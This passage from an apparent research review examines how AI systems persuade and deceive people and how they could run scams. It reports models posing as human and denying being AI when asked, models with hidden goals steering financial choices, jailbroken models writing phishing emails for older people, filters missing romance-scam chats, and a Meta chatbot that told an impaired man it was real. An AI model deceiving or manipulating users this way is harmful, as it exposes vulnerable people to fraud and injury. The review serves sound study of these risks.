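Jones and colleagues also used an AI to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, after checking a sample of its labels against human ones. Flattery had the clearest link with success. When the AI adviser complimented the person in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even allowing for how the person had opened the conversation. That is equivalent to the difference between persuading 50% of people and persuading about 71%.

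The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. The model might have complimented people more if they already seemed ready to agree. Even if flattery did contribute, it can't be the main source of an AI's influence, because GPT-5 was very persuasive while using it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Appeals to experts or institutions were associated with failure, although evidence shows that scammers rely heavily on authority. However, these appeals occurred in only 6% of conversations, and the association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other tactics. Citing research on a physics puzzle, as an adviser might, is also very different from calling someone and claiming to be a federal agent.

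### Who was harder to mislead?

The students in the first three experiments completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which researchers have also used to study scam victims. Within each experiment, the link between scores and persuasion was weak and inconsistent. When Jones and colleagues combined the data from all three, people whose total score was one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's answer (p = 0.005).

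Most of this came from one of the scale's ten parts, need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. People who scored higher on it were harder to persuade, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation. After correction for multiple tests, this result remained significant for changes in confidence but narrowly missed significance for changes of answer (p = 0.054). None of the other nine parts, including self-control, had a significant effect after correction. These effects are small. In the third experiment, feedback cut the always-wrong adviser's success by 27 points, about seven times the difference associated with one standard deviation on the questionnaire.

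Ibrahim and colleagues' review also lists a low need for cognition as a risk factor for relying too much on AI. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested the opposite, but the students in it could not question the adviser, so a willingness to think may help mainly when people have an argument to examine. Danry and colleagues found no evidence that higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses trick questions, protected people from deceptive feedback.

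People who considered themselves knowledgeable were no safer in any of the three studies. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly, but the AI persuaded them just as easily. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who thought they knew more were no better at judging when the AI was right. In Danry and colleagues' study, people who claimed to know more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02).

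The causation in that last result may be reversed. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation could have made them feel better informed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it.

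All of these measure how much people think they know. Real knowledge may protect them better, since students who were confident and correct resisted false arguments more than others.

### The prediction from human advisers

In Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advisers, sounding confident hurt inaccurate advisers when people got feedback and helped them when people didn't. If people treat AI the same way, an assistant that is confidently wrong should keep its influence as long as nobody checks its answers. Jones and colleagues' results fit this prediction well, since four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the AI's influence when people got no feedback.

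But they did not vary how certain the AI sounded. Steyvers and colleagues did, though they did not test how a mistake affects people's trust. So there is good evidence that people trust an inaccurate AI more when they get no feedback, and that they believe an AI more when it sounds certain, but neither study shows whether a confident mistake reduces trust more than a hesitant one.

Some earlier experiments with human advisers found that people can learn who is reliable without feedback. They may notice that a guess is obviously absurd, or that an adviser keeps agreeing with things they already know. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed the second clue. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with participants exactly half the time, on questions that participants had answered wrongly half the time. An accurate assistant in everyday use will confirm much of what its users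 know, so they may judge it better than these students could.

In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), people chose between an adviser who was usually right and one who usually agreed with them. They picked the agreeable one 51% of the time without feedback, but only 17% of the time with it. Each group had only about 30 people, but the difference is very large. An assistant that tells users what they want to hear could therefore seem accurate to people who haven't checked its answers.

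### From quiz questions to real decisions

The exact percentages would probably differ outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers, and few people have strong feelings about canoes. Someone about to move their savings has more reason to check. The researchers measured beliefs straight after each conversation, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

The AI's task also made large effects more likely. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always took the opposite view to the user's and defended it at all costs, which an ordinary assistant doesn't do. This left people plenty of room to move towards its view, which is one reason the average shift was as high as 48 percentage points in some groups. Other studies of AI persuasion typically find shifts of 5 to 15 points.

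The participants also differed from the people who lose the most money to scams. The students in the first three experiments averaged about 21 years old, and all attended one American university. The other participants were recruited online, and the median age in Steyvers and colleagues' study was 34. These experiments can't show whether a retired person would be easier or harder to mislead, or whether that would differ between a physics puzzle and a pension question.

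An assistant that is always wrong is also unrealistic, since few people would keep using it. Ordinary assistants are more like the adviser that was right four times and then wrong. In the first experiment, that adviser persuaded 96% of the unsure students who heard it argue for a false answer, although there were only 24 of them. Everyday feedback may even increase this danger, because a user who finds a few answers correct has good reason to trust the next one, even when it is wrong.

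Feedback outside the laboratory is also rarely as quick or clear as a correct answer on the screen. Losses from bad investment advice may take years to show, and the user may blame the market. Even people who could check at once don't always do so. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that an LLM had made up. The lawyers had professional training, a client to protect and a way to look up each case.

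## How well do AI systems carry out a scam conversation?

In one small trial, AI systems handled the friendly conversation in a scam well enough to fool most people for a week. Researchers know much less about whether an AI could then get someone to hand over their savings, because they cannot ethically test it. The quiz experiments don't answer this question, since those advisers had only five minutes to defend an answer, while a romance-baiting scammer has to get a stranger to reply, win their trust over weeks and then get them to pay.

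### Inside the scam compounds

Most of the work in these scams is conversation, according to people who have done it. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders about scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal gangs house their workers and often hold them by force. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

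The researchers mapped one scam division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by the division's human resources employees. About 87% of the staff contacted strangers and built their trust. The other 13% were managers, who took the scam victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. The paper's summary presents 87% as the share of scam labour that software could readily take over, but other operations may divide the work differently. A headcount also doesn't show how much of a scam's success depends on the managers.

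The handover from workers to managers seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described such a system. One said a manager took over the account as soon as a victim agreed to invest. Another passed each victim to a different team once the relationship was stable, and so did not know how the company took the money.

Until the handover, workers follow scripts. A Malaysian trafficking victim described being trained to give the target "emotional value" and then copying and pasting ready-made dialogue. New workers therefore need little experience or talent, which is one reason the researchers think an LLM could replace them.

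For now, workers mostly use AI as an aid, and all 34 of the most recent interviewees named ChatGPT. One who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. An all-male team posing as soldiers used face-swapping software on video calls so that its members could share one persona and use it to scam several people at once. Fewer than 35% of the 34 interviewees described trials of more ambitious tools, such as software that writes the opening messages or lets one worker chat with several victims at once.

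Insiders said that cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than using AI for the same work. Gangs also make money by selling workers their freedom, and one interviewee's family paid $40,000. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, reports that the researchers think this income gives gangs less reason to automate. The absence of reports of fully automated scams is therefore weak evidence that AI can't run them.

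### Getting a first click

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI at the contact stage. They recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and sent each of them one to three AI-written phishing emails. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page that explained the study.

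Of the 108 volunteers, 12 (11%) clicked a link. With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be from 6% to 18%. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about 4.5% of the emails produced a click.

The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI writes better scam emails than a person does. It also had no younger volunteers, so it provides no evidence on whether age makes people more susceptible. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been unusually cautious because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several messages within a few days. But people who sign up for such a study may also be more willing to open an unfamiliar email.

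The paper calls the 12 people "compromised", which is a strong word because they only clicked on an offer of coffee and gave away no money or passwords. Still, a click can lead to a loss. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

The emails from Meta's model produced 8 of the 12 clicks, while those from OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models produced none. There were too few clicks to rank the models, and the offers in the emails may have mattered more than which model wrote them. In a separate test of six models, safeguards against writing such emails were uneven.

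Even if AI-written emails are no more tempting than human ones, a criminal can cheaply produce thousands of different versions, which makes them harder for filters to recognise. The study supports the modest conclusion that AI can write phishing emails that some older people click on.

### A week of texting

Trust-building is a harder test for AI because one odd message can spoil days of work. Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day trial in early 2025 with 22 participants, who believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. Participants texted two partners on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a human and the other was an AI agent, software built around an LLM that could carry on the conversation by itself.

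The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since withdrawn. It wrote short, informal messages, waited before replying and kept summaries of earlier days so it could refer back to them. It posed as either a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi, depending on which persona was of the opposite sex to the participant.

Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. The AI began with small talk and moved on to food, hobbies and childhood memories. On the fourth day it pretended to be ill, which drew sympathy. On the fifth day it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh day it asked the participant to install the app and review it.

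Greenberg reports that by the end, participants trusted the AI more than the human, with average trust scores of 3.78 and 3.31 out of 5, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The difference was not significant on whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076).

Participants also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener, and another said that talking to it was "almost addictive". The AI made some obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself twice, but people accepted the excuse that it was being forgetful.

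When the partners made their requests, 46% of participants (about ten people) installed the AI's app and 18% (about four people) installed the human's. These numbers are small, though headlines and summaries have cited the percentages as evidence that AI is the better scammer.

### Ten people against four

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but that depends on how many people installed both apps, which they don't report. Everyone met both partners, so only people who installed exactly one app provide evidence about which partner was more persuasive. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four had refused the AI, the figure would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.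 If all four had refused it, the figure would be 18%.

The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked for help with an app it claimed to have worked on. People may be more willing to do a new friend a favour than to try a recommended game, whoever is asking. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason to use two apps, but swapping them for half the participants would have separated the effect of the app from the effect of the partner.

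Another 10 people started the trial but withdrew, citing lack of time or interest, so people who were bored by their partners had often left before anyone asked them to install anything. If none of the 10 would have agreed, counting them lowers the AI's success rate from 46% to about 31%, and the human's from 18% to about 13%. The withdrawals weaken the comparison between the AI and the human less, because everyone who stayed had talked to both.

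The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Greenberg says the researchers described the human as an expert in romance scams, but they acknowledge in the paper that their human partners lacked the months of experience that real scammers have. The partners also lacked the desperation of workers who face violence if they miss a quota. Real scammers already draft their replies with ChatGPT, so a gang deciding whether to automate would be comparing an AI alone with a person who uses AI. None of the human partners in the trial used AI.

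Part of the AI's advantage may have been that it was nearly always available. It replied within minutes and restarted the conversation after long silences if the participant seemed open to it, while the human partners chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. The AI's advantage might be smaller over workers in a scam compound, who work long hours and have scripts for keeping a conversation going.

Other features of the trial probably made people more compliant with both partners. Each partner introduced themselves as part of the study team, so the app seemed to come from someone connected with a university. Participants had also agreed not to tell others about their experience until the study ended, whereas scammers have to arrange that kind of secrecy themselves.

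The researchers argue that their results are conservative because the participants were probably more comfortable with technology than typical victims. That may be true, but they didn't test it, and people who are good with technology aren't necessarily wary of a new friend. The trial gives good evidence that an LLM can keep up a friendly conversation for a week. It gives fairly good evidence that people liked this AI more than these particular humans, and only weak evidence about how much more readily people do what an AI asks than what a human asks.

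### Pretending to be human

According to Greenberg, only one participant worked out without help that a partner was an AI. Several others had doubts, usually because the AI's answers seemed so knowledgeable. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers. The partner said he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. The agent was following the researchers' instruction to deny being an AI.

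Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and compare it with scam victims who see the warning signs only once they know about the fraud. The result also fits truth-default theory, since choosing which of two partners was an AI is much easier than questioning, during a pleasant conversation, whether a friend is real.

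Gressel and colleagues tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were playing a human character. They put each of five questions or challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", to each model 20 times. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

Greenberg reports that when the researchers tested newer models in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the other person objected that using AI to deceive people was unethical. But when the person simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. A worried victim is more likely to ask than to argue about ethics.

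Anthropic told Greenberg that the trial did not reflect its current safeguards, and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the pitch for a fake investment. Both sides could be right, because a model may refuse to continue once money comes up but still be willing to pose as a human in chats for weeks beforehand. A gang that hands victims over to a person before mentioning money would avoid that refusal.

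Software that screens messages fails for the same reason. The researchers used an LLM to generate 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building, and ran them through three filters that companies offer to developers. None of the filters correctly identified any of them. One filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of simulated tax scams and 76% of simulated online-shopping scams, but those contain threats or demands for payment, which the romance-baiting conversations did not.

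OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of the romance-baiting conversations, compared with 0.4% of ordinary chats. Its detection rate was still zero because the researchers counted every flag as a false alarm, since the flagged content was harmless. In one case, the filter flagged an affectionate joke as harassment. The higher rate may only reflect the length of these conversations, since each extra message is another chance of a false alarm. OpenAI's filter and Google's were also designed to find abuse rather than fraud. The test shows that these filters miss the friendly stages of a scam, but it doesn't rule out a filter that could detect them.

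### Talking people into a financial choice

A scammer who has won someone's trust still has to change what that person does with their money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this. Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on choices about finance, public policy and health.

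In the finance experiment, 3,309 people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with the AI, which had a hidden instruction to promote one of the funds. In the steered condition, the researchers also told the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the unsteered condition, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group instead read cards that favoured one fund. Afterwards, everyone divided the money again.

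The table shows how often people switched sides when the AI or the cards argued against their first choice.

| Subject | Steered AI | Unsteered AI | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The AI had its largest effect in finance, where it also strengthened the views of people who already preferred the fund it was promoting. In the steered condition, 49% of these people moved at least half of their remaining money into that fund, compared with 42% in the unsteered condition and 17% with the cards.

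The effect shrank when people had something to lose. Each American participant received a real bonus of $1, which they could keep or invest in the strategy they had chosen. In the steered condition, 62% invested some of it, compared with 60% in the unsteered condition and 52% with the cards. The AI therefore increased investment by 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 27 to 30 points for switching between the funds. Talking to the AI did not significantly change whether people asked to discuss their plan with a professional adviser.

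Investing the bonus was not a foolish choice either. The dollar could double, stay the same or fall by half, so the possible gain was twice the possible loss. The AI promoted the safe fund to some people and the risky fund to others, so some of the people it persuaded ended up with a more cautious plan than they had started with. The experiment measures influence over financial choices, which a scammer needs, but not willingness to make a terrible choice.

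The study also had no group that talked to an impartial AI. The AI differed from the cards both in not being impartial and in being able to answer questions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. Some of the effect in finance could come from good explanations rather than manipulation.

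### More manipulation, similar results

Explicitly telling the AI to manipulate people made surprisingly little difference. In finance, the AI with these instructions was significantly better than the one without them at strengthening people's existing views, but not at changing their choice of fund or getting them to invest the bonus. In health, the instructions did help the AI change people's minds.

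Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy. The steered AI used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies and the unsteered AI in 8.8%, but their success rates did not differ significantly. The AI tended to be less successful in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful where it attacked a group of people or cast doubt on institutions and other sources of information.

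The last of these tactics resembles the way Charlotte Cowles's callers isolated her from people who might have helped. However, the correlations don't show that the tactics caused the results, because the AI may have used different tactics on people who were already resisting. The researchers also identified the tactics with another AI, which was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to be difficult. Such errors can hide a real relationship.

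Fear may still work in scams, because a call from a supposed federal investigator who knows where you live is much more frightening than an exaggerated warning about a government policy. The more useful finding is that an AI with a hidden goal can be persuasive without obvious manipulation, so someone who watches for threats and flattery could miss it.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison with an impartial AI, which the DeepMind study lacked. The researchers assigned 233 people to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first tried to help the user. The other two had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics to choose from.

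Participants imagined themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. For each situation, they rated four options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns and rated the options again. In the shopping scenarios, one of the harmful options resembled an online scam. It was a cheap product with hardly any reviews, available only by pre-order from the supplier's own website.

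In the shopping scenarios, a hidden aim alone raised the odds that people rated the planted option above the best one by a factor of 5.24, compared with the helpful AI. Adding the psychological tactics raised the factor to 7.96. These factors multiply the odds rather than the probability. If 20% of people with the helpful AI had preferred the planted option, for example, about 57% would have preferred it with the hidden aim and 67% with the tactics as well. In the emotional scenarios, the factors were 5.52 with the hidden aim alone and 5.71 with the tactics added. Overall, Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list of tactics made the AI more effective.

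Both experiments therefore suggest that the goal matters more than special training in manipulation, possibly because an LLM can already be persuasive and a list of tactics adds little. If so, a lack of expertise is less likely to hold criminals back.

However, participants in the second study were choosing on behalf of an imaginary person and had no money at stake. The researchers also excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions, to protect them from harm. Those people may be among the most vulnerable users, and the study didn't test how they would respond.

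The AI in the study was also more like a dishonest shopping assistant than a romance scammer. Participants knew they were using an AI and had no particular reason to think it was working for someone else. The study is therefore more relevant to companies that might bias their own assistants than to criminals who pretend to be human. People who use a company's assistant have already asked for advice, so the AI doesn't need to spend weeks befriending them before recommending something.

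### Taking the money

The evidence is weakest for the stage when victims lose their money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs reserve this stage for their most skilled staff because one mistake can waste weeks of grooming. Those staff have to improvise, judge the victim's mood and respond at once to objections. Besides talking to the victim, they have to run the fake trading site and move the stolen money.

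An LLM might well be good at answering objections, as the quiz experiments suggest. But victims who hesitate over their life's savings will object in different ways from students who are unsure about a quiz question. The gangs are cautious because managers don't want to test AI on a valuable victim, so their caution doesn't show that AI would fail at this stage.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026) tests whether LLMs will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, in which a seller takes payment for something that will never arrive. Both the buyers and the sellers are AI models, so the test can show whether a model will ask for the money and what it writes, but not how many people would pay.

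Scammers also want information, and there is some evidence from real people about giving it away. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes research by Britain's AI Security Institute in which 16,000 people played games of deception. AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of players, even though players had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. However, a secret in a game is worth much less than a bank passcode, and players expect other players to try to trick them.

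Real cases can't yet show how well AI systems carry out a scam conversation. Bengio and colleagues conclude that criminals' use of AI for scams is well documented, but that there is only limited systematic data on how common and serious the harm is.

The most plausible near-term scam therefore uses AI for the first two stages and people for the last, as Gressel and colleagues expect. This would limit how fast losses could grow. The division in Myanmar had about 40 people in its top 13%, and only some of them took money from victims. If AI produced ten times as many trusting victims, those few people couldn't handle them all. The gang would have to train more people for the last stage, pursue only the richest victims, or let the AI ask for the money as well.

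## Which users and patterns of use are likely to suffer the most harm?

If AI conducts scammers' conversations, each one will cost them less, so they can pursue people they now ignore. This may be AI's biggest effect on who gets scammed. When an ordinary assistant misleads its own user, nobody is choosing targets, so the harm depends on what people ask, how readily they follow the answer and whether they can undo the result. Some of the predictions below come from experiments with AI, some come only from research on human scammers, and several are inferences.

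### Whom can a scammer afford to pursue?

A scammer can expect to make money from a conversation when:

chance of payment × expected payment > cost of the conversation

Suppose a victim would pay $2,000. A conversation that takes up $50 of a worker's time is worthwhile for the scammer only if the person has more than a 2.5% chance of paying. If software can hold the same conversation for $1, the threshold drops to 0.05%, or one person in 2,000. The threshold falls by the same factor for people with little money. For someone who could pay only $100, it drops from 50% to 1%.

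*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses similar reasoning to explain why so many scam emails tell absurd stories. Of the emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who reply is slow work. An absurd story puts off people who would have corresponded for hours and then backed out, so the few who still reply are much more likely to pay.

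Herley's formulas also show how cheaper conversations can increase the number of victims. Suppose 100,000 people reply to a scammer and 100 of them would eventually pay $2,000. The scammer doesn't know which 100, but can rank a payer above a non-payer 90% of the time. If staff handle the conversations at $50 each, the most profitable plan is to pursue about 370 people, of whom 19 pay. If software handles them at $1 each, the most profitable plan is to pursue about 30,000 people, of whom 90 pay. The number of victims rises almost fivefold, even though people are no more gullible and the software is no more persuasive than the staff. The 71 extra victims are all people the scammer would have ranked too low to pursue at $50 a conversation.

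Cheap conversation also helps small-time criminals survive a run of failures. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 will all fail. Herley points out that at $20 per conversation, this would leave the scammer $20,000 in debt. At $1 per conversation, the loss would be $1,000.

Scammers would also have less reason to put off doubters with an absurd story. If they used fewer such stories, people who rely on spotting absurd messages would lose some of their protection.

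The main objection to Herley's explanation is that it has no data on which emails make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that beginners may send the Nigerian emails because they can't afford anything better, and that most of them may fail. But the threshold calculation doesn't depend on why scammers mention Nigeria. Insiders in scam compounds also described dropping people who had little money or kept doubting, as the calculation predicts when labour is expensive.

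More seriously, the cost may not fall as far as $1. *I Do Intend to Deliver* notes that the operator of an AI-run scam still has to pay for the text of every conversation, including those that lead nowhere. Talking to the wrong person can also be risky. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), scammers screen people partly to avoid exposing their infrastructure to investigators who pose as victims. And if a person still has to take over when money comes up, only the earlier stages get cheaper. The prediction that scammers will pursue more unlikely victims is therefore fairly safe, but the fivefold increase is only an illustration.

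### People with cognitive decline

In the Rush experiment, few people with dementia spoke to the fake agent, but most of those who did cooperated. A scam worker with a quota might give up on someone who misses calls and sends muddled replies. Software can keep trying for months, so exposure could rise sharply among people with dementia, who seem unusually susceptible. This is an inference from the arithmetic above and one experiment with a human caller.

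Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, documents a case involving a company's chatbot rather than a criminal. The user, Thongbue Wongbandue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had never regained his mental focus after a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and was waiting for a dementia screening.

Wongbandue used Facebook Messenger to keep in touch with friends in Thailand. It also gave him access to "Big sis Billie", Meta's chatbot character. His first message to it was the single letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot flirted with him and suggested meeting, even though he told it he had suffered a stroke and was confused. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It assured him that it was, and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

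On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase for a trip. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of it, his wife hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. He fell on the way to the station and died three days later. His family found the messages only after the fall.

The chatbot did not ask for money, and the exchange ran to only about a thousand words, so this kind of harm evidently doesn't require weeks of grooming. A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name in small type, next to a blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Wongbandue did ask whether the character was real, but he asked the chatbot itself, which was the source of the deception.

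Meta's internal rules did not forbid its chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Horwitz found that its chatbots were still doing both. This single case shows that a product can deceive a vulnerable user, with serious consequences, even when no criminal is involved. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether a healthy man would have believed the chatbot.

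### Lonely people and AI companions

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a companion reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained the link.

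Few of these users can be completely isolated. About 93% of survey respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one used an AI companion, about four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

What people tell an AI companion may affect their risk more than how many friends they have. In an 11-country survey by the youth organisation Young Life, most respondents with a companion said they had friends or family who were harder to open up to than the AI (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). The scammers who called Charlotte Cowles had to order her not to talk to her husband. If someone already takes their worries to a chatbot first, a deceiver who controls the chatbot gets some of that secrecy without asking.

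People's beliefs about LLMs are also easy to change. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed American adults short videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, while a control group saw no video. Among the 470 participants, those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that LLMs have mental capacities, such as intentions and memory. The result held in a second study with 604 people, who also used an LLM to look up facts. In that study, people who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

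However, people can believe that software has intentions without obeying it. The evidence doesn't show that users of AI companions lose more money or that lonely users are easier to mislead. The Rush experiment found no link between loneliness and cooperating with a fake official, but it didn't test the effect of friendship.

Loneliness is also too common to identify likely victims by itself. Parker (2026), in *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study*, describes a survey in which almost half of the young adults reported loneliness. A more useful warning sign might be that a person has stopped telling anyone else about decisions they discuss with a companion.

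### Distress and the search for work

People in **financial distress** already face the kind of crisis that scammers often have to invent. Someone facing eviction on Friday has little time to check a loan offer. Human scammers already target people in debt, and if AI made conversations cheaper to run, even small payments would be worth pursuing. The total stolen from poor people might remain modest, but losing $100 of rent money can lead to further losses that fraud statistics don't count.

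People in **medical distress** may be more likely to get bad advice from an ordinary assistant than to meet an AI scammer. Someone with a frightening diagnosis has a strong reason to ask about treatment and may badly want a particular answer. Horwitz reports that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to make false statements, for example that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. This doesn't show that any patient received such advice.

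Some experimental evidence supports the concern. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts less and did worse than people without it. But the participants were not deciding on their own treatment. Illness might make people check more carefully, or leave them too tired to check at all.

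**Young job-seekers** are a clearer case because human scammers already target them successfully. The FTC found that younger adults are much more likely than older ones to report losing money to job scams. Someone who has applied for 50 jobs expects to hear from strangers and give them personal details, so a fake employer's first request looks normal. An LLM could interview hundreds of applicants at once. If each victim lost $300, a scammer who spent $50 per interview would need to succeed 17% of the time to break even, but one who spent $1 would need to succeed only 0.3% of the time. Any estimate of how much AI would add to these losses is still an inference.

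### Experts and the feeling of familiarity

Expertise helps when people know enough to spot an error, but according to an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, it may hurt when a subject merely feels familiar.

Researchers gave 199people, with an average age of 46, six difficult multiple-choice questions. One was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil (Colombia). Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories of what they had checked.

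When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it. Each standard deviation of familiarity raised the odds of agreeing by about 50% and cut the odds of answering correctly by about a third. But people who were more confident in their final answers were more often right, so actually knowing the answer seems to have protected them.

The study used participants' ratings of their own familiarity with the topic, which don't establish expertise. Participants gave these ratings after seeing the chatbot's answer, so a plausible answer could have made the topic feel more familiar. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that skilled professionals may also rely on AI too much when they don't have time to evaluate its answers. They give the example of lawyers, working in their own field, who cited invented cases in court filings.

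Confident experts may also be at risk outside their own field. A surgeon can test an assistant on surgery, find it accurate, and then trust it about pensions. In the quiz experiment, an adviser similarly gained influence by being right four times before it was wrong. The assistant writes equally fluently about both subjects, and the surgeon may be used to making quick decisions. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment with 199 members of the public doesn't test it directly.

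### Warmth and the decision to check

Yazan and colleagues also varied how friendly the chatbot was. One version wrote in a neutral style. The other rewrote the neutral version's answers, keeping the facts the same, but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = 0.030). If 50% of people agreed with the neutral version, for example, about 67% would agree with the warm one. Warmth did not significantly change whether people questioned the chatbot, consulted another AI or opened an ordinary website.

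This result needs some caution because warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right, although that effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). People may agree more with a friendly source whether or not it is mistaken. Warmth also did not significantly reduce correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without correct answers falling because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

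Whether participants checked a chatbot's answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Those who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no significant difference, so people were not checking because they had noticed errors. The people most at risk from a confident falsehood may therefore be a fairly stable group who rarely check anything.

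Checking did not always help either. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading results. Searching probably works better for questions such as whether a company holds a financial licence.

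Flattery may add to the effect of a friendly tone, since it was associated with greater persuasion in the quiz experiments. Companion apps combine flattery and friendliness with a habit of daily use. Romance scammers use the same combination, but they also plan to take the victim's money.

### Long relationships and surrendered judgement

*Victim as a Service* describes how human scammers often spend weeks or months lowering a victim's defences. The AI that Gressel and colleagues tested had only one week.

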